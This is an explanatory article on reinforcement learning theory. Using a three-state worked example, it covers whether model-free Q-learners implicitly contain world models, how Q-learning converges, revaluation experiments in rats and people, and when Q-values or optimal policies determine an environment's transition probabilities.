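# Acting optimally without a world model: Q-tables, value-equivalent models and the theorems that say general agents must have one

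## States, values and what counts as a world model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent might be a program that plays backgammon or a robot that picks up empty drink cans. It observes its situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and ends up in a new situation. Over many steps, it learns to collect as much reward as it can.

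Methods for training such agents differ in whether the agent learns how its environment works. A model-based method learns a description of what each action leads to, or receives one from its designer, and uses it to compute good actions. A model-free method learns from experience which actions lead to reward, without such a description. Sutton and Barto (2018) treat both as legitimate in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, and in the opening chapter they place current methods on a spectrum from trial and error to deliberate planning. Several researchers have nevertheless proved theorems to the effect that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned how its environment works, whatever method trained it. The meaning of those theorems depends on the exact definitions of a few terms, especially "world model".

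### Environments, rewards and policies

The basic object is a controlled Markov process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function P(s' | s, a), also called the dynamics, which gives the probability of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto describe this as a restriction on the state more than on the process, because the state must include everything about the past that matters for the future.

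A controlled Markov process doesn't specify an objective for the agent. Adding a reward r(s, a, s') for each transition and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 turns it into a Markov decision process, the usual setting of reinforcement learning. Defining the environment separately from the reward is useful because agents can pursue different goals in the same environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use the controlled Markov process alone and give their agents goals instead of a fixed reward.

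The discount factor fixes how much a later reward counts now. If the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the total it tries to maximise, its return, is

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes on the next step, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. An endless stream of rewards of 1, one per step, is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so totals stay finite even when the task never ends.

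A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Some policies select actions at random with fixed probabilities, and some depend on the whole history rather than just the present state. A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that also takes a goal as input, so it can act differently in the same state when given a different goal.

### Values and the Bellman equation

The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect, on average, if it starts there and follows that policy. In a finite Markov decision process at least one policy does as well as or better than every other policy from every state. Such a policy is optimal. V(s) stands for the value of state s under an optimal policy, and Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Two formulas connect them:

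V(s) = max_a Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s') + γ V(s') ]

According to the upper formula, a state is worth as much as the best action available in it. The lower one takes each state the action might lead to, adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of that state, and averages the results by their probabilities. Putting one into the other gives the Bellman optimality equation:

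V(s) = max_a Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s') + γ V(s') ]

Each state has one such equation, and the values of other states appear on its right-hand side, so the equations must be solved together. For a finite process with γ below 1, the system has exactly one solution. Several policies may be optimal, but they all share the same V and Q.

### An environment with three states

An environment with three states and two actions, L and R, is enough to show all of this. From state 1, L leads to state 2 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2, while R leads to each with probability 0.5. From states 2 and 3, both actions lead back to state 1. Entering state 2 gives a reward of 1, every other transition gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

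Since states 2 and 3 lead straight back to state 1 and pay nothing on the way, each is worth 0.9 × V(1). The reward attached to state 2 does not make that state more valuable to be in, because the agent has already collected it on arrival. For state 1 the two actions give

Q(1, L) = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V(1)

Q(1, R) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V(1)

L is better whatever V(1) is, so V(1) = 0.8 + 0.81 × V(1), which gives V(1) = 0.8 / 0.19 ≈ 4.21. The remaining values follow from V(1).

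| State | Action | Next state | Average immediate reward | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | 2 (probability 0.8) or 3 (0.2) | 0.8 | 4.21 |
| 1 | R | 2 (probability 0.5) or 3 (0.5) | 0.5 | 3.91 |
| 2 | L or R | 1 | 0 | 3.79 |
| 3 | L or R | 1 | 0 | 3.79 |

The figure of 3.91 for R is the value of choosing R once and L on every later visit. An agent that always chose R would get only 0.5 / 0.19 = 2.63. In states 2 and 3 the choice makes no difference, so four deterministic policies are optimal, and all four have the same Q-values.

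The last column of the table, written out for every state and action, is a Q-table of six numbers, one for each pair. An agent with a Q-table can act optimally by looking up its current state and taking the action with the largest entry. But an agent that knew only V(1) = 4.21 and V(2) = V(3) = 3.79 could not choose between L and R, because it would still need to know how likely each action is to lead to state 2 and the reward for arriving there. Sutton and Barto describe Q as storing the results of every one-step look-ahead. Those results already include the averaging over next states, so the agent does not need to repeat it. Q-learning, a model-free method, fills in such a table from experience alone.

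However, a Q-table is specific to one reward function. If the agent received the reward of 1 for entering state 3 instead of state 2, R would become the better action in state 1, even though the transition probabilities would be the same.

The difference in size between these objects is clearer in larger environments. Richens and colleagues ran their experiments on a randomly generated controlled Markov process with 20 states and 5 actions. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is a list of 20 actions. A Q-table for one reward has 20 × 5 = 100 entries. The transition function has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries, of which 1,900 are free to vary, because the 20 probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1. Many of these entries were zero in the experiment, but a learner that does not know in advance which ones has to allow for all of them. The three-state environment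 has 6 Q-values and 18 transition probabilities, 12 of them free.

### Three meanings of "having a world model"

Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the meaning of "world model" is still ambiguous, and that some would count even a policy as implicitly containing one. Zhu's own definition covers a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. That is too broad to help much in deciding whether capable agents must have a world model, because the answer depends on the meaning, and at least three meanings are in use.

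The most familiar kind of world model in reinforcement learning is a component that predicts next states and that the agent uses to plan. Sutton and Barto describe a model as "something that mimics the behavior of the environment", and planning as deciding what to do by considering possible future situations before they happen. The survey *World Models* (2026) similarly describes an internal model that predicts how the environment evolves and how that depends on the agent's actions. For the three-state environment, such a component would store the probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and a separate procedure would use them to solve the Bellman equation. An agent that runs on a Q-table has no such component. You can usually tell whether an agent has this kind of model by reading its design because, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) observe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World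 Model"?*, the engineers who build a model-based system decide where the model sits and how it learns.

A different meaning concerns information that an outsider could work out from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation P̂ of the transition function whose error stays within a bound:

| P̂(s' | s, a) − P(s' | s, a) | ≤ ε

If the true probability that L leads to state 2 is 0.8, an estimate of 0.75 has an error of 0.05. A bound of ε = 1 is uninformative, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent able to pursue many goals determines approximate transition probabilities, with a bound on the error. An outsider who gives the agent one goal after another and watches which action it takes each time can calculate the probabilities to within that bound. Richens and colleagues are explicit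 that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, find the same pattern in related results, where the theorist treats the agent as a mapping from tasks to policies and recovers the model by querying that mapping at different inputs. The conference version of the paper by Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is more accurate than "need", which suggests that the agent draws on the model when it acts, something the proof does not show.

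Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often use "world model" to mean an internal representation of the present state. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network receives camera images. If the network's activations encode the robot's position on a floor plan of the room, the network has a world model in their sense, even if no part of it predicts where the robot will be after it turns left. They deliberately leave the effects of actions to future work. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between a "state" component that accounts for the current environment and a "dynamics" component that governs how the state changes.

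Li and colleagues add conditions to keep their definition from applying to everything. The function that reads the state out of the network must be simple, such as a linear function. For the model to count as learned, an equally simple function must not be able to read the state directly from the input. The agents in the three-state environment fail this condition because they receive the number of the state as their input, so they have a representation of the present state before any learning. Li and colleagues also refuse to infer a model from good performance. Their example is a program that uses a table of move sequences to predict every next board in tic-tac-toe without error. They find it unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game.

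An agent can have a world model in one of these senses but not in another. It may have an accurate planning component, yet an outsider may recover little of that information from its behaviour, either because the agent plans badly, a case that Richens and colleagues mention, or because it pursues only one goal and so shows one pattern of behaviour. Conversely, the definition of recoverable information does not require the agent to have a part that makes predictions. Li and colleagues note that some well-known networks that their designers named "world models" do not necessarily contain a world model by the state-representation definition. It is best to reserve "world model" for the approximation of the transition function with bounded error, since the theorem on goals is about that, and to say "planning component" or "state representation" where one of those is meant.

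### The dispute

Necessity theorems infer from how well an agent performs that it must have learned a model of its environment. They go back to the good regulator theorem of 1970, which Conant and Ashby took to show that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues conclude that no training method can produce an agent that generalises to long tasks without the agent learning a world model, and that this removes a main reason for preferring model-free methods. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. A Q-table looks like a counterexample. The six numbers computed above make an agent optimal in its environment, none of them is a transition probability, and Sutton and Barto write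 that Q allows the choice of optimal actions "without having to know anything about the environment's dynamics". The three-state environment also meets the conditions that Richens and colleagues set, which are finitely many states, at least two actions, probabilities that stay fixed over time and a route from every state to every other. Either the table contains a model that nobody put there, or the theorems assume more of a capable agent than optimal behaviour for a single reward.

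## How tabular Q-learning finds optimal actions without a model

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gives the full proof that it works and describes it as a way for agents to learn to act optimally "without requiring them to build maps of the domains". The agent starts with any table, such as one full of zeros, and changes one entry after each action.

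### The update rule

Suppose that the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s'. It then replaces Q(s, a) as follows:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ max_b Q(s', b) ]

The expression in square brackets is the target. To compute it, the agent looks up the largest entry for the state it has just reached, which is its current estimate of the future reward it can get from there. It multiplies this estimate by γ and adds the reward it has just received. The agent then moves the entry being updated a fraction α of the way towards the target, where the step size α is between 0 and 1. Every other entry stays the same.

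The target resembles the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for Q, but the equation averages over all possible next states, weighted by P(s' | s, a), while the target uses only the one the agent observed. The agent doesn't need the probabilities because the environment already produces next states with the right frequencies.

The target uses the maximum Q-value over all actions available in s', regardless of which action the agent takes next. The agent can therefore explore, even at random, and still learn the values of the optimal policy rather than those of the policy it follows while exploring.

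These are the first six updates for an agent in the three-state environment, with every entry starting at zero, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5:

| Step | State and action | Next state | Reward | Target | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, L | 2 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | Q(1, L) = 0.50 |
| 2 | 2, L | 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 | Q(2, L) = 0.23 |
| 3 | 1, L | 3 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | Q(1, L) = 0.25 |
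| 4 | 3, R | 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.23 | Q(3, R) = 0.11 |
| 5 | 1, R | 2 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.23 = 1.20 | Q(1, R) = 0.60 |
| 6 | 2, R | 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 | Q(2, R) = 0.27 |

In step 2 the agent receives no reward, but the entry for state 2 rises because state 2 leads back to a state where the agent has earned a reward. Value spreads backwards through the table this way, one transition at a time. By step 6 the table wrongly ranks R above L in state 1, the only state where the choice of action matters, because the agent's single try at R happened to lead to state 2. If the agent always took the action with the largest entry, it would now take R and might not return to L for some time, so it has to keep trying both.

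With enough experience, the lucky and unlucky outcomes average out. Suppose the entries for states 2 and 3 have already reached their correct value of 3.79. Taking L in state 1 then gives a target of 4.41 when it leads to state 2 and 3.41 when it leads to state 3. If the agent uses a step size of 1/n on its nth try, the entry is the mean of all the targets so far. After ten tries, eight of which led to state 2, that mean is 0.8 × 4.41 + 0.2 × 3.41 = 4.21, which is the correct value. The agent has in effect averaged over next states with the right probabilities, but it has kept only the number 4.21 and no record of how often L led to each state.

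### Why the table converges

Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry converges to its correct value with probability 1 if the following conditions hold. The rewards must be bounded. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. And for each state and action, the step sizes α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on that the agent uses on successive tries must satisfy

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞  and  α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

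The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the entry can reach the right value however bad its starting value, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the entry eventually settles. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements. Step sizes of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on shrink too fast, and the entry may stop short of the right value. With a constant step size of 0.5, half the weight always rests on the latest outcome, so the entry for L keeps fluctuating.

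The theorem requires infinitely many tries, and Watkins and Dayan point out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random environment with fewer. It does not establish how many tries a good policy takes in practice. The theorem also assumes a separate entry for every pair of state and action, and Watkins had already found that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations.

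The proof is easiest to follow in two parts. Imagine first that the agent did know the transition probabilities and could replace every entry at once with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

(TQ)(s, a) = Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s') + γ max_b Q(s', b) ]

If the entries of two tables differ by at most d, their maxima for any next state also differ by at most d. Averaging over next states can't increase the difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so after the replacement the tables differ by at most γd. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. The correct table is the one it leaves unchanged, so each round brings any other table closer to the correct one. With γ = 0.9, a table of zeros for the three-state environment starts with a largest error of 4.21, which falls to at most 0.42 after 22 rounds.

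The real agent can't carry out this operation because it doesn't know P. But the target it computes from one transition equals (TQ)(s, a) on average, so each update is a small step towards the improved table plus a random error with a mean of zero. Tsitsiklis (1994) analysed Q-learning as a noisy version of the operation from dynamic programming, the standard family of methods for solving a Markov decision process whose probabilities are known. The step-size conditions make the accumulated noise die away, and the contraction brings the table towards the correct values. The textbook *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a similar argument and adds that the policy of always taking the action with the largest entry becomes optimal. In the three-state environment, this policy becomes optimal well before the values are exact. The correct entries for L and R differ by 0.30,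 so the agent chooses correctly once each is within 0.15 of its true value.

In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) checked the convergence result with Lean 4, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Zhang's version uses one step-size schedule for the whole table, which is closer to what practitioners do than setting step sizes from a separate count for each state and action.

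Watkins and Dayan's own proof takes a different approach, which bears directly on whether the table contains a model. They imagine writing each experience (the state, the action, the next state, the reward and the step size) on a card, stacking the cards in order and playing a game with the deck. To take action a in state s, the player works down from the top to a card that matches both and accepts it with a probability equal to its step size. If the player accepts the card, they receive its reward, move to its next state and continue with the cards below. Otherwise, they keep searching down the deck. At every point in learning, the entries of the Q-table are exactly the optimal values for this game. As the deck grows, the game's transition probabilities converge to those of the real environment, so its optimal values do too.

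The deck is thus an estimated model of the environment, and the Q-table is the exact solution to that model. But the deck exists only in the proof, since the agent uses each card once and then discards it.

### Why the table stores Q and not V

An agent that stores only V needs the transition probabilities and rewards to choose between L and R. Without them it also can't learn optimal values the way a Q-learner does, because the maximum in the Bellman equation for V is outside the average over next states. The agent would have to average the outcomes of each action before it could tell which action is best, and a single transition doesn't give it an average. Suppose it tried L and R once each from state 1 and kept the better result. The probability that at least one of them leads to state 2 is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the better result would be worth 0.9 + 3.41 = 4.31 on average, more than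 the correct 4.21. In the equation for Q, the maximum is inside the average and is taken only over the table's entries for the next state, so one transition is enough for an unbiased update. Storing a number for every action takes A times as much memory, where A is the number of actions, but it lets the agent learn and act without P.

### What counts as model-free

A learner is model-free if it learns values or a policy from experience without storing an estimate of the transition function. Q-learning is clearly model-free. Other algorithms are harder to classify, because such an estimate can take many forms and it isn't always obvious whether a learner has stored one.

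Strehl and Li (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to prove that an agent can learn efficiently without a model, so they needed a precise definition of "model-free". They based it on memory. With S states and A actions, a transition function has S²A entries. They call an algorithm model-free if its memory is always o(S²A), meaning that the ratio of its memory to S²A falls towards zero as the environment grows. They concede that this is "somewhat unintuitive", since people usually think of a model-based learner as one that keeps information about transitions and a model-free learner as one that keeps only values.

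A Q-table has SA entries, so the ratio is 1/S, or one twentieth with 20 states and one thousandth with 1,000. R-max, a standard model-based algorithm, fails the test because it needs memory proportional to S²A in the worst case. Strehl and Li's algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, passes. It changes an entry only after several tries, so it stores five items for each state-action pair: the Q-value, a running total, a counter, a time and a flag. In the three-state environment that comes to 30 items, more than the 18 transition probabilities. The definition classifies algorithms by how their memory grows, so it can't be used to decide whether a particular agent in a particular small environment has a model.

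Experience replay makes it harder to say whether a learner is model-free. The learner saves its transitions in a buffer and reuses them for later Q-learning updates. DQN, the system that learned to play Atari games from the screen, works this way, and researchers usually call it model-free. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argue that the buffer has much in common with a model. If a learned model perfectly matched every transition so far, and the agent used it only to generate experience from states it had already visited, the updates would be indistinguishable from replay.

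Watkins and Dayan had noticed the connection in 1992. They described replay as putting used cards back into the deck. An agent that replays its stored transitions endlessly learns the optimal actions for that sample. Suppose the buffer holds ten tries of L in state 1, seven of which led to state 2, and ten tries of R that split evenly. Endless replay with suitable step sizes would bring V(1) to 0.7 / 0.19 = 3.68. A planner that estimated the probability as 0.7 and solved the Bellman equation would get the same value.

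Under the storage definition, whether a learner with a replay buffer counts as model-free depends on the size of the buffer. A learner that never discards transitions does not count, because its buffer grows without limit. At four numbers per transition, 500 transitions already take up as much room as the 2,000 entries of the transition function for 20 states and 5 actions. A learner whose buffer has a fixed maximum size does count. So does one that keeps the latest 100 transitions for every state and action, because its memory grows only in proportion to SA. Counting how often each next state followed in those transitions gives an estimate of every transition probability with a standard error of at most 0.05. The buffer therefore contains a world model, in the sense of an approximation with bounded error, even though the algorithm is model-free by the storage definition.

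A replay buffer is still a limited kind of model. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that the agent can't query it about states it has never visited, and in a rich environment the current state will seldom appear in it exactly, so it is little use for planning ahead from that state. But it can work as well as a learned model, or better, for improving a table or network of values. They compared Rainbow DQN, a descendant of DQN that uses replay, with SimPLe, which learned a neural-network model of each Atari game and trained its policy entirely on simulated play. With its settings adjusted for learning from little data, Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score on the same 26 games after 70,000 interactions with the game, where SimPLe had used 102,400, and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It also used only 3.2 million replayed transitions, compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million simulated ones.

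It therefore makes sense to treat replay as a borderline case and to use plain Q-learning, which discards every transition after one use, when arguing about whether capable agents need a model.

### What the table cannot do

The weakness of a Q-table shows when the environment changes. Suppose an agent has learned the correct table for the three-state environment, and then either the reward of 1 moves from entering state 2 to entering state 3, or the reward stays put but the probability that L leads to state 2 drops from 0.8 to 0.2.

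| | Q(1, L) | Q(1, R) | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's table | 4.21 | 3.91 | L |
| Correct values after the reward moves | 2.33 | 2.63 | R |
| Correct values after the transition changes | 2.33 | 2.63 | R |

In both cases the agent keeps choosing L, and while it does, its return from state 1 averages 0.2 / 0.19 = 1.05, when it could be getting 2.63. An agent that stored the transition probabilities and rewards separately could correct the one that had changed, solve the Bellman equation again and switch to R without trying L under the new conditions. The Q-learner can lower its entry for L only by taking L repeatedly. With α = 0.1 and outcomes arriving in their average proportions, that entry needs seven visits to fall below the entry for R, even if the entries for states 2 and 3 stay fixed. The entry for R is then still too high, and the agent has to correct it by experience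 as well.

A Q-learner would end up with the same six numbers whether the reward had moved or the action had stopped working, because the correct new table is the same in both cases. A model-based agent would have changed a different part of its model in each case.

### Revaluation tests on animals and people

Psychologists have used this weakness for decades to find out what controls an animal's behaviour. As Drummond and Niv (2024) explain, Edward Tolman's theory that animals learn which outcome an action produces implies that they should change their behaviour both when the outcome loses its value and when the action stops producing it. Edward Thorndike's theory that reward strengthens a habit of responding to a situation implies that the habit should persist after either change. The first change corresponds to the change of reward in the three-state environment, and the second to the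 change of transition.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviewed the experiments on the first kind of change and interpreted them in terms of reinforcement learning. In a typical experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet. The experimenters then reduce the value of the pellets, either by feeding them to the rats before the test or by pairing them with illness. In the test, the rats can press the lever again but get no food, so they can't learn from the test that pressing now leads to something they don't want. A rat that relies on stored action values should press as much as before, while one that works out what pressing leads to should press less.

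After moderate training, rats press the lever less for the devalued food, but after extensive training they press about as much as before. If they learn two actions for two different foods, they remain sensitive to the devaluation even after extensive training. Entering the food magazine, the last step before eating, also seems to remain sensitive, though Daw and colleagues consider the evidence for that weaker.

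Different brain lesions produce each pattern. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habits, stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes them insensitive even after moderate training. Daw and colleagues concluded that the brain has both a model-free system and a model-based one, and that the one with the more certain estimate controls the action. Their simulations reproduced the shift to habit in the simple lever task. The model-based estimates were more certain early on because each new experience updated all of them at once. The model-free estimate for the lever press later became more certain, but only because the simulation assumed that each step of planning adds some error. Because the data were qualitative, the simulations support the account but don't confirm that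 assumption.

A rat that keeps pressing the lever after its reward has been devalued may still know what the lever does. The lesion studies suggest that either the habitual or the goal-directed system can take over when the other is damaged, so insensitivity to devaluation shows only that a model isn't guiding the action.

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested people on both kinds of change. A later modelling paper, *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, describes the basic task. Participants learned two sequences of three images, each followed by a different reward. They then saw each sequence only from the second image onward. In one condition, the experimenters had swapped the two rewards. In the other, they had swapped the third images between the sequences but kept each image's original reward. Finally,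 participants chose which first image they would rather start from.

Plain Q-learning predicts no change of preference after either the rewards or the transitions are swapped, because participants never saw the first images again and so could not update the values of those images. An agent with a complete, up-to-date model would switch its preference in both cases. Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted after both changes, but more readily after the reward swap than after the transition swap. They attribute this to a successor representation, a stored prediction of which states will follow that is kept separate from the rewards.

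A model-based learner could show the same asymmetry if it learned about rewards faster than about transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a learner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions, as an alternative explanation for how 130 low-risk drinkers behaved in a related task. The difference between the two conditions therefore doesn't show which of these mechanisms people use, but a table of action values that changes only through direct experience can't explain why they switched at all.

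## What an optimal value function or policy reveals about the environment

A Q-learner discards each transition after one use, but those transitions determine the values in its final table. Someone who had only the table could in principle use the Bellman equation to work backwards to the transition probabilities. The equation is normally used to compute values from known probabilities, but someone who already has the values can treat the probabilities as the unknowns.

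### One equation for each state and action

Suppose that the outsider has the correct Q-table for the three-state environment and also knows the reward function and the discount factor. The largest entry for each state gives V, so the outsider can calculate what it is worth to arrive in each state, which is the reward for entering it plus the discounted value of being there. These arrival values, r + γV, are 0.9 × 4.21 = 3.79 for state 1, 1 + 0.9 × 3.79 = 4.41 for state 2 and 0.9 × 3.79 = 3.41 for state 3. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the unknown probabilities that L leads from state 1 to each state, the Bellman equation for the entry of 4.21 is

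3.79 p₁ + 4.41 p₂ + 3.41 p₃ = 4.21

The probabilities must also add up to 1. That makes two equations for three unknowns, and the solutions form a line:

p₂ = 0.8 − 0.379 p₁  and  p₃ = 0.2 − 0.621 p₁

Here p₁ can be anything from 0 to 0.322. The true dynamics are at one end of the line, with p₁ = 0. At the other end, L leads to state 2 with probability 0.678, never leads to state 3 and otherwise leaves the agent in state 1. The agent then reaches state 2 less often per try, but a failed try delays it by one step instead of two, and these two effects cancel exactly. All six Bellman equations still hold, and they have only one solution, so the two environments have the same Q-table.

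The table doesn't determine whether an agent that leaves state 1 can ever return. In the true environment, both actions in states 2 and 3 lead back to state 1. But the entries for those states would still be 3.79 if every action in them led to state 2 with probability 0.379 and to state 3 otherwise. The agent would then never return to state 1, and it would earn 0.379 per step on average, which gives a value of 0.379 / 0.1 = 3.79.

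The same count works for any finite environment with S states and A actions. Each state-action pair has S − 1 free probabilities, and its entry in the table supplies one equation, so S − 2 of them generally stay free. The whole table therefore leaves SA(S − 2) dimensions free, which is 6 out of 12 for the three-state environment and 1,800 out of 1,900 for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. In special cases, an entry determines more. For example, if it equals the highest arrival value and only one state has that value, the action must always lead to that state.

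If the outsider doesn't know the reward either, the table doesn't rule out any transition probabilities. For any choice of them, the table is correct if the reward for taking action a in state s is Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) V(s'). For example, L could always lead straight back to state 1 if the reward for taking it were 4.21 − 3.79 = 0.42.

### What more rewards add

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, asked when Q-values do determine the dynamics, and their answer depends mainly on how many rewards the agent has learned about. Suppose that the agent has a second Q-table, for a reward of 1 on entering state 3 instead of state 2. The arrival values are now 2.37, 2.13 and 3.13, and the entry for L in state 1 is 2.33. The new equation simplifies to

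p₂ = 0.8 − 0.763 p₁

Both equations hold only if p₁ = 0, so L must lead to state 2 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2. The alternative with 0.678 fails because L would never reach the state that now gives the reward, so L's entry in the second table would be 2.21. The same two sets of arrival values determine the probabilities for the other five state-action pairs. Together, the two tables contain twelve numbers, as many as there are free probabilities.

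For the general case, Letcher and colleagues arrange the arrival values in a matrix with a row for each reward and a column for each of the S states. If the matrix has rank S, the Q-values determine the transition function. They prove that almost any choice of S or more rewards achieves this. A short derivation shows that a slightly weaker condition is enough. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the rows of the matrix only need to span the space of all functions on the states when combined with a row of ones. If they don't, and all the probabilities are above zero, the probabilities can be changed with every equation still satisfied. The condition requires at least S − 1 rewards, which is 2 for the three-state environment and 19 for 20 states.

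This agrees with a result Letcher and colleagues prove for environments where each action can lead to at most N states. Generally, N − 1 rewards are enough if the outsider knows which states those are, and 2N − 1 are enough otherwise. An outsider who knew that L can only lead to states 2 and 3 would need just the first table.

The extra rewards also have to give new equations. Doubling a reward doubles every arrival value and every entry, so it gives the same equation again. Reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition, where Φ is any function of the state, adds no information either, because it subtracts the same constant, Φ(s), from the Q-values and the arrival values for a given starting state s. Letcher and colleagues show that, with four or more states, some environments have dynamics that can't be determined from a single reward, even if the outsider has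 the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor.

### Deterministic environments

Inferring the transitions is much easier if the outsider knows that each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Each Q-value then depends on the value of one next state instead of an average over several. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, describes how to find that state when the reward is known and depends on the state and action. Subtracting the reward from Q(s, a) and dividing by γ gives the next state's value, which identifies the state if no two states have the same value. In a small tabular test with precisely calculated values, the method found the right next state for every state-action pair.

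Letcher and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, almost any single reward function is enough. But the exceptions include some of the most natural reward functions. In a maze where the agent is rewarded only for reaching the exit, the optimal value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit. The Q-values show whether a step brings the agent closer, but they don't distinguish between two squares at the same distance. Adamczyk suggests breaking such ties by using value functions for several tasks, since the true next state must be among the candidates for every task.

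Letcher and colleagues also tested how many goals were enough in practice, using three versions of FourRooms, a small grid world. One goal was enough to recover the dynamics almost perfectly when moves were deterministic. They used four goals when wind could push the agent off course and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

### Learned tables contain errors

An agent's learned Q-values are usually only approximate, and working backwards from them can magnify the errors. In the three-state environment, if the entry for L in state 1 is too low by 0.01 in both tables, solving the two equations gives a probability of staying in state 1 of about 0.05 instead of 0. Letcher and colleagues prove that the error in the probabilities is at most a constant factor times the error in the Q-values. This factor is large when the rewards give nearly the same equations.

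An unfinished Q-table may not correspond to any environment. After the six updates in the Q-learning example, the entry for L in state 3 was still zero because the agent had never tried L there. But by then the table's arrival values were all at least 0.10, so no transition probabilities could make their average zero.

Letcher and colleagues extract a model from an imperfect table using P-learning, which keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts the probabilities to satisfy the Bellman equation as closely as possible. They suggest that a model compatible with an agent's Q-values may be viewed as one possible belief of the agent about its environment. When the tables leave some dimensions of the model free, the result of tabular P-learning in those dimensions depends on its initial guess, so that part of the extracted "belief" comes from the person doing the extraction.

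### Optimal actions without the numbers

A policy reveals less than a Q-table because it gives only the best action in each state, not how much better that action is than the others. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) works out how much of the dynamics an outsider could recover knowing only the optimal actions for every possible reward of a certain kind. The answer depends on which variables the reward function can take as input.

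If the reward can depend on the state and action but not on the next state, even knowing the optimal policies for every such reward is not enough to identify the environment. Batra gives a formula for all the environments that have the same optimal actions under every such reward. Applied to the three-state environment, the formula gives an example in which both actions in state 1 do nothing with probability 0.45 and otherwise work as before, and both actions in states 2 and 3 do nothing with probability 0.5 and otherwise lead back to state 1. L now leads to state 2 with probability 0.44 instead of 0.8, but the optimal actions are the same as in the original environment under every reward for states and actions. Batra proves that the advantage of one action over another is also always the same in such a pair of environments. If there are S states and all the transition probabilities are above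 zero, the indistinguishable environments close to the true one form a family of S(S − 1) dimensions, whatever the number of actions. For 20 states, that is 380 dimensions.

Rewards that depend on the next state remove this ambiguity wherever the agent has a choice of actions. To tell the sluggish environment from the original, the outsider could offer 1 for taking L in state 1 and staying there, 0.1 for taking R in state 1, and nothing else. R is then optimal in the original environment, where L never earns anything, but L is optimal in the sluggish one, where it earns 0.45 on average. Batra's proof uses the same idea. Whenever two environments differ in where an action leads, some reward on the next state makes the action worthwhile in only one of them.

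When rewards depend only on the current state, the outsider learns even less. Batra gives an example with two states and two actions in which action b is always more likely than action a to lead to state 1. In one environment the probabilities from state 0 are 0.6 for b and 0.2 for a, and in another they are 0.5 and 0.4. In both, b is optimal if state 1 has a higher reward than state 0, and a is optimal if it has a lower one, so no choice of state rewards makes the optimal policies of the two environments differ.

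These results assume that the outsider knows the optimal actions for infinitely many rewards. Batra leaves open how far a finite number of well-chosen rewards would narrow down the possible environments. The agents that Richens and colleagues study pursue many goals, so they also provide the outsider with many policies, whereas an agent trained on one reward provides only one.

### The information in a single policy

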